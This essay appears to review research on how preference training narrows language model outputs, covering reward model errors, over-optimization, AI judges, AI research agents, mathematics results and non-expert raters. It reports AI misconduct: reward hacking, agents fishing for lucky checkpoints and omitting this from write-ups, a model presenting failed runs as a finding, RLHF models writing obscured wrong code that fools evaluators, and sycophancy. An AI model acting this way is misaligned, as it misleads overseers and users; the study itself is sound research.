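Ying and colleagues also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. They report 81.8% for this type in their abstract, but that is the best model's score in English. The three models average about 65% across both languages.

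### Why errors at the top matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much damage a reward model's errors do, depending on where they occur. They describe each answer's true quality by its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The reward model assigns ranks too, but may put answers in the wrong order. If training reaches the best possible distribution for a given β, the average true rank of the trained model's answers is

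∫ g(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and g(u) is the true rank of the answer that the reward model places at u. This average is also the trained model's win rate against the starting model. The KL divergence from the starting model depends only on β, so a bad reward model moves the language model just as far as a good one does, but to a worse place.

The top of the ranking matters most because of the factor exp(u/β). At β = 1, the 10% of answers that the reward model ranks highest make up 15% of the trained model's output. At β = 0.1 they make up 63%, and at β = 0.01 they make up practically all of it.

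Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers ("top c% wrong") with one that reverses the order of the worst ("worst c% wrong"). With c at 50%, their formula gives these win rates against the starting model:

| β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
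| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

A reward model's errors in ranking the worst answers hardly matter, because the trained model soon stops giving those answers. Errors in ranking the best answers do little harm at first but ruin the result as training continues. For example, if the reward model ranks the top half of answers in reverse order, the answer of median quality gets the highest reward, and strong training makes the model give little else.

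A smaller error is closer to the worry about lost excellence. If the reward model reverses the ranking of only the top tenth of answers, the win rate peaks at about 92.5% and then falls toward 90%. The trained model is still far better than the one it started from, but it now produces merely good answers in place of its best ones, and an average win rate would barely show this.

These are constructed cases, and nobody has shown that real reward models rank the best answers backwards. A reward model might instead give excellent and good answers the same score. In that case, training to the optimum would leave excellent answers as rare among the good ones as they were before training.

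### What the reward model overrates

The rise and fall in the table's last column is an example of reward over-optimization, in which higher scores from the reward model eventually go with worse answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller proxy reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers then trained language models to score well with the proxies. As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell, following

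gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for each proxy. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the peak came later and was higher. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods.

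Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that quality falls because the language model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and the language model learns to ramble. Simple random noise in the scores would not explain the fall. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, only by less than the scores suggest.

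Over-optimization therefore differs from a pull toward the middle, because it moves the model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, which may be neither typical nor good. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. Frequent goblin mentions may make answers more like each other, but they don't bring them closer to ordinary text.

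Viswanathan and colleagues produced a similar failure on purpose. They trained a reward model on comparisons, 80% of which favored responses that followed instructions correctly and 20% of which favored responses with hedging words such as "possibly". They then used it to train a language model, which at first answered a riddle with "most likely a Casino" and later put "possibly" into almost every sentence. The language model also became worse at following instructions.

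They argue that the underlying problem is that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers when asked to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A leading reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win. Across a larger set of such questions, four reward models scored a right answer clearly above a wrong one in 93–99% of pairs, but gave two equally good answers roughly equal scores in only 35–45%. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* does not cover this problem, because it assumes that equally good answers always get the same score.

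Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how uncertain each score is, group answers with similar scores, and reward each answer only by its group's rank. This was clearly better than using the raw scores in ten of 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following, and never clearly worse. But an excellent answer and a good one may land in the same group, and training would then no longer favor the excellent one.

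### Sharpening a rubric on strong answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a rubric reward to try to distinguish more finely among the best answers without rewarding irrelevant features. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and a smaller model checks whether the answer meets each one. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

They tested these rubrics on 1,000 prompts by checking how often the rubric favoured the same answer as GPT-4.1 did when it compared the two directly. The initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from Qwen3-8B, the stronger, post-trained version of that model. Ties counted as disagreements, so the lower figure does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. If the rubric had tied on 30% of the Qwen3-8B pairs, for instance,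 it would have agreed with GPT-4.1 on 58% of the rest. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, so an expert might call few of its answers excellent.

The remedy is to show GPT-4.1 two strong answers along with the current rubric and have it add, split or rewrite criteria until the rubric separates them. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for saying the patient needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other changes. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other 22.

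The full procedure selects the two answers in a pool that score highest under the current rubric, uses GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric to separate them, and repeats. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and compared it with the finished Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base won 5–11% of comparisons in the three areas shown here.

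| Rubrics refined on | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

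Refining the rubrics with pairs of great answers helped more than using pairs of good ones, especially for judging strong answers. The case for using diverse answers is weaker, since diversity raised win rates by at most three points and slightly lowered agreement on pairs of strong answers. In longer training runs on health and finance, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline.

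GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the "correct" preferences and judged the final comparisons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model for all three so that disagreement between judges would not blur the results. The win rates therefore measure how well a rubric passes on GPT-4.1's preferences, not whether people would agree with them. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, provides a partial check. Scores on it rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the language model's own answers gave 0.304, so the initial rubrics had no advantage over it. Training the ordinary reward model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers instead lowered the score to 0.280.

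For their general prompts, the researchers left out creative writing and other requests with many good answers, such as a bedtime story. Their results therefore provide little evidence about requests where lost variety is most noticeable.

### Model judges and expert readers

Writing is a harder test, because experts often disagree about it and a checklist captures only part of what makes it good. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five datasets into 4,729 judgements of writing quality, most of them by experts. The table shows how often several models agreed with the human judgements in three of these datasets.

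| Model | Human against machine text | Two human texts | Crowd ratings of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 59.6% |
| Skywork reward model | 90.3% | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 51.0% |

GPT-4o almost always preferred the machine's text to the human one. In one example from the paper, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, however, agreed with the experts about two-thirds of the time, and the Skywork reward model did so in 90% of cases. But Skywork did worse than guessing when both texts came from skilled human writers, which is the closest of these tests to telling excellent writing from good.

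The last model in the table learned from about 1,000 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, on the assumption that the edited version was better. Its 99.8% score overstates how well it judges quality, because Pangram, a program that only detects machine-written text, scored 100% on the same pairs. Its 67.3% on pairs of human texts is better evidence, since Pangram scored only 47.3% on those. The model did no better than guessing on the crowd ratings, so either ordinary raters value different things from experts or their ratings are too noisy to predict.

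Nine professional writers then compared machine-written drafts with edited versions. They agreed with the trained reward model 66% of the time. When its scores differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when the gap was more than three points. Even a reward model trained on expert edits is therefore least useful for comparing texts of similar quality. *LitBench* (2025) reports a similar limit for reward models trained on Reddit users' preferences between stories. These models beat every untrained judge, but disagreed with people about 40% of the time on newly generated stories.

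Experts sometimes prefer AI prose to human prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers, nearly all from creative writing master's programmes, compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models were given only instructions and examples. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that such fine-tuning also removed many of the clichés that had put expert readers off. The passages were at most 450 words long and followed detailed prompts. Still, language models can evidently learn to write short passages that experts admire, so the difficulty of getting such writing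 from them may lie partly in recognising and rewarding it.

Model judges can also undervalue human research writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. An AI judge rated the human reviews 310 Elo for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490, a gap that means it almost never preferred the human review. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the right papers.

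*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found much better agreement when AI systems had written all the research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This test could not reveal a preference for machine writing over human writing. It also covered only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

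## Does the narrowing hold back AI research assistants?

Researchers increasingly use language models to propose ideas, run experiments and prove theorems. A model's best answer may matter more in this work than its typical one, which suggests an argument against using preference-tuned models as research assistants. If most of the value of research comes from rare good ideas, and the narrowing removes rare ideas, then narrowed models make poor researchers even if they are excellent at everything else. According to *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), once a model's answers settle on a few familiar kinds, further samples mostly repeat them, and rare but stronger solutions seldom appear.

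The argument also assumes that nobody can make up for the loss by searching longer. In mathematics, at least, that assumption now looks wrong.

### Novel ideas, repeated many times

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known test of AI research ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers who work on language technology. Some wrote proposals, and others rated these alongside proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel (5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale) and slightly less feasible.

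To produce the AI proposals, the model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Its ideas therefore varied little, though they did not seem conventional to experts.

The figure of 200 is rough. Si and colleagues treated two ideas as duplicates if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues later found, with different embeddings, that many answers expressing different ideas also score that high. Nobody knows how often 4,000 ideas from people would repeat. 200 ideas on one topic are also more than a research group could pursue, so the repetition mainly wasted computing time, unless the best ideas never appeared.

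In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas from people and from the model. Each expert spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. After execution, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, including on novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas came out ahead on several measures, so how novel an idea looked beforehand was a poor guide to how it turned out.

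### Having the idea is only part of the work

More recent models have attempted whole projects. Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

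Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method brought 15% of SDPO's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. Sol's method also seems to have been copied from earlier work.

Some of the shortfall must come from trouble carrying out ideas rather than a shortage of them, because newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper also fell short. A model that already knows the good idea doesn't need variety to find it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

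In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's everyday work and saw the same imbalance. The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

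### Do the rare answers disappear?

Most tests of whether training removes rare answers use mathematics and code, where a program can verify a correct answer even if it is unusual. They also mostly involve reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, so they are more relevant to narrowing in general than to preference training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions as the number of attempts grew. The RL-trained models solved far more problems on the first attempt, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more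 efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but does not give it new ones.

A simple case shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the base model about 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 60%, but the base model solves over 99%.

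One reply is that some of the base models' successes after many attempts were lucky guesses. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, so a model making hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that standard, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the competition problems where the difference was clearest. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and found valid reasoning in most of the solutions to hard problems that they checked by hand, but they could check only a small sample.

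Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty, and reports that the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed on no matter how many attempts it made. The starting model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so the comparison was not with a base model. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that RL-trained models gain some solutions that were practically out of reach before, but usually lose more than they gain.

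Rare correct answers can therefore disappear during training, though how many are lost depends on the recipe and on what counts as correct. The argument about guessing matters a great deal for research, because a mathematician can't use a right number reached by wrong reasoning, even though it earns a point on a benchmark.

### Many wordings of fewer methods

A model could also solve more problems but use fewer methods on each one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call the range of methods approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions differ in approach if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different point of view, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions they compared, and GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85%, so Lee and colleagues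 used it to count approaches on a larger scale.

The usual measures of variety could distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at separating two approaches from three or three from four. Correct solutions to the same problem share most of their words, and rewording a solution often changed the variety score more than using a different method did.

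The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, before and after several kinds of RL. The first two columns of figures give the share of olympiad problems solved within one attempt and within 32.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 | Approaches in 16 correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| RL for correct answers | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| The same, with a bonus for varied wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 |
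| The same, with a bonus for varied equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 |
| The same, with a bonus for varied approaches | 29.7% | 65.0% | 1.43 |

Ordinary RL removed about a fifth of the approaches, but the trained model solved more problems than the base model within 32 attempts. The base model might still overtake it with more attempts, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. The two measurements also come from different problems. Lee and colleagues could count approaches only on problems where every version of the model produced at least 16 correct solutions, so the lost approaches were other ways of solving problems that the model could already solve.

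Rewarding varied wording led the model to use fewer methods and phrase them in more ways. About 81% of the gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach. Rewarding varied approaches did even worse, because the model learned to satisfy the particular judge that gave the bonus. The count in the table comes from a different judge.

Trying a variety of methods is still useful. Lee and colleagues told three models which method to use on each problem, then compared sets of solutions that were the same size but covered different numbers of methods. The sets that covered more methods gave better results, whether the user took the most common answer, let a scoring model choose, or counted any correct answer as a success. In a related experiment, training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives.

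### How a search finds what one sample would miss

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. Narrowing can spoil this in two ways. It can make the successful attempt rarer, or it can make the attempts alike. If 1,000 attempts amount to only ten different ones, the chance of success drops to about 1%.

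A long search can do much better than repeated sampling if it can check its progress. For example, a proof might have five steps, each of which an agent (a model that works through a task on its own) finds one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 100,000 tries. If a checker confirms each step as soon as the agent finds it, the agent needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. Several agents can also divide up the approaches and share what failed.

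All this depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose we replace a program that never errs with a reviewer who accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts with one correct answer, the reviewer accepts about 51, and 50 of those are wrong. Drawing 10,000 attempts doesn't help, because the number of wrong answers the reviewer accepts grows as fast as the number of correct ones.

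### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians can check proofs almost perfectly by writing them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A proof can't pass just because it sounds right, and people only have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they meant. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and they reached a solution in 88 hours (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*), although people dispute how much it owed to earlier human research.

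But the number of agents can't be the whole explanation. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and the company said that almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average effort at about three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. That rules out thousands of agents per problem but leaves room for a lot of trial and error within one attempt.

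OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. Such a low success rate is still valuable when the work can be checked, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the other proofs within days and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

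*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by December, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. Of the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often in their papers, djbinder counts 32 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

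The models did more than search for counterexamples, which takes persistence more than insight. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. djbinder finds that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Mathematicians who looked at the October papers also found more than persistence in them. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick from two recent papers in the solutions to two entirely unrelated problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes clever new ideas that people have yet to absorb in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Leech and colleagues are less enthusiastic about the originality of one of the most important results, a step toward the Riemann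 hypothesis, whose main contribution was to make two existing methods work together.

These judgements are compatible, because a technique that is common in one field can be rare in another. A model can therefore rely on well-known techniques and still produce a proof that nobody had thought of.

The 2026 results refute the claim that today's models are too narrow to make discoveries. They don't show that narrowing is harmless, because a model with more varied ideas might have solved some of the 3,600 or so problems that this one didn't. OpenAI has released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders know little about how the model searched.

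### Where the checking is weaker

Experimental research has weaker checks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, used a task with a clear measure of success. Participants had to shorten the running time of a program that fine-tunes a model. Those working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those working with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

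But chance can make a measurement misleading. In the test that Owen and Bye describe, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made old methods look new. More attempts made this research worse because a better score could come from luck instead of a real improvement.

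The models do less well when experts have to judge the work as a whole. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

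This is the closest match to what the worry predicts, though only the reuse of ideas suggests that the models lacked less typical ones. A model could have plenty of good alternatives and still gain nothing from them if it stopped at its first attempt or chose its own weaker work. The 17-point gap between two leading models with similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks also suggests that much depends on how developers train their models, not just on whether they use preference judgements.

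None of these studies of deployed models isolates the effect of preference training. To do that, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks and tools before and after preference training. The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow this comparison, but models with 7 billion parameters are probably too weak at research for the result to mean much.

### Plausible and shallow

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, includes both kinds of work. Researchers can test whether a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, or whether a method for detecting hidden flaws finds one they planted. They have no such test for whether a proposed definition of deception covers the cases that matter, or whether a safety method that works on today's models will still work on far more capable ones. For now, people answer these questions by reading arguments and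 deciding whether they are convincing.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the main danger in handing alignment research to AI is "slop", work that looks good to the people who asked for it but doesn't address the hard part of the problem. He considers this a greater danger than deliberate sabotage by the model. A company might adopt such a solution, see it work on current systems and find out that it was inadequate only when a much more powerful system was already running.

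The argument applies even if a model's outputs vary widely. A model might write 20 different essays on how to define deception, all readable, well organised and shallow. Training on approval from people who can't tell a deep answer from a plausible one would produce such essays. More variety wouldn't help these readers, who would be like the reviewer fooled by 5% of wrong answers.

The standard reply is that judging research is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Reviewers regularly assess papers they could not have written, and an AI system can help them by pointing out flaws. Wentworth had already disputed the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), and computer science offers clear exceptions. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no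 method can decide for every program whether it stops. Checking can be harder than writing because the writer can choose a solution that is simple to check, while the checker has to assess whatever solution they receive.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two. He agrees that conceptual work is much harder to evaluate than experiments, but argues that automated experimental work could come first and help with the conceptual work. For example, researchers could run many experiments on how to oversee models and detect misleading arguments, then use the best methods on conceptual questions. This plan is reasonable if methods that work on questions with checkable answers also work on questions without them, but that is hard to verify.

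The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Results in mathematics show that models can do deep and original work when a wrong answer can't pass for a right one. In Epoch's experiments, capable models overstated weak results even when a score was available, and experts caught this by checking the work in detail. This supports human review, but the review required skilled people and a known human result for comparison.

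A similar design might work for conceptual questions. Researchers could choose questions on which experts once disagreed and now largely agree, have a model trained only on text from before the agreement answer them, and mix its answers with what people wrote at the time. Experts from a neighbouring field who don't know how the questions were settled would then judge the answers. There would be some support for Leike's optimism if they picked out the answers that held up, and for Wentworth's worry if they preferred fluent answers that turned out to miss the point.

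## What happens when the raters are not experts?

Many of the people whose judgements train language models can't check the answers they rate. InstructGPT's contractors had to rate answers on whatever subjects the prompts raised, and anonymous visitors to public comparison sites vote on answers to their own questions. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right still has to choose one, and will probably go by what is easy to see, such as how well an answer reads, how confident it sounds and how closely it resembles answers the rater already knows.

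### Two mistakes from one shortcut

A short program shows how this can go wrong. To find a name in a sorted list, the program checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the name, and repeats. Each time, it computes the position halfway between two others, low and high. The familiar way to write this in Java is (low + high) / 2. A less familiar way is (low + high) >>> 1, which halves the sum by shifting its binary digits one place to the right.

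The familiar version fails on very long lists. Java's standard whole numbers stop at about 2.1 billion. If low and high are both around 1.5 billion, their sum is too large to store, so Java turns it into a negative number and the program crashes. The unfamiliar version handles the same sum correctly. The mistake is easy to miss, and Java's library contained it for about nine years.

Both programs work on a list of ten names, so a rater who tests them that way may prefer the faulty one because it looks like every other search program and the correct one looks strange. Suppose 70% of raters do. At β = 0.1, the best possible distribution would multiply the faulty program's odds by about 4,800. A model that started out writing the correct version ten times as often would end up writing the faulty one 99.8% of the time. More than 29% of raters would have to know about the bug for the correct version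 to win most comparisons.

Typicality bias breaks ties between answers that are equally good, whereas here one answer is better but the rater can't tell which. The earlier calculation that familiarity hardly matters for factual questions relied on raters choosing the right answer 90% of the time. If they can only guess, that figure falls to 50%, and a slight preference for the familiar answer can decide which one they choose.

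The shortcut usually works, since familiar answers to everyday questions are mostly right. It fails on the questions for which people need an expert.

Raters have used such shortcuts in some studies. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which tested health chatbots, raters found accuracy hard to judge but felt surer about clarity, relevance and conciseness. They still penalized missing information and factual errors, including subtle ones, that two AI judges tended to overlook.

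### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model better at convincing such raters without making it better at the task. They gave 7-billion-parameter models two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

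Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, with the story in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how their judgements changed after RLHF.

| Task | Approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
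|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely increased. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the same questions became harder to judge.

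In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers, which would expose the faulty search program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The model learned to write wrong programs that also passed the tests the students later made up. These programs had more tangled logic, which made the errors harder to find by reading. The students missed these errors despite spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

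The story results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the stories. The language model received only shortened versions, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these left out information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

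Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, so most of the gain came from the stories. They did not repeat the tests with human raters.

In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Many raters are like this, but that does not justify withholding most of the story from the language model, which then could not have learned to answer correctly even from a perfect judge. The experiment shows that a model may learn to sound right when it can't find the right answer, though the corrected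 version suggests that it may gain more by being right when it can find it.

The programming result is stronger, even though about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### When agreement scores higher than correction

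A rater can also see whether an answer agrees with the user, even without knowing the facts. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to endorse what users believe even when this is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when RLHF with a KL penalty makes this worse. If a prompt contains a false belief, the best possible distribution changes the probability of agreement by

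Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

where A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more likely exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones.

If β is large, only average rewards matter, and fine-tuning increases agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average. If β is small, the highest-scoring answers dominate. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and score 0.5, and the other half agree. Most of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 2. Corrections have a higher average reward than agreeing answers, 0.5 compared with 0.2. After fine-tuning with β = 1, the model still agrees about half the time. With β = 0.5 it agrees 70% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always.

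Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Raters may choose the agreeing answer because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception and so can't see that anything needs correcting. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answers, as on public comparison sites.

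Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the view and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common, while on the others it made agreement rarer. Although the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, the remaining ones could still mislead many users.

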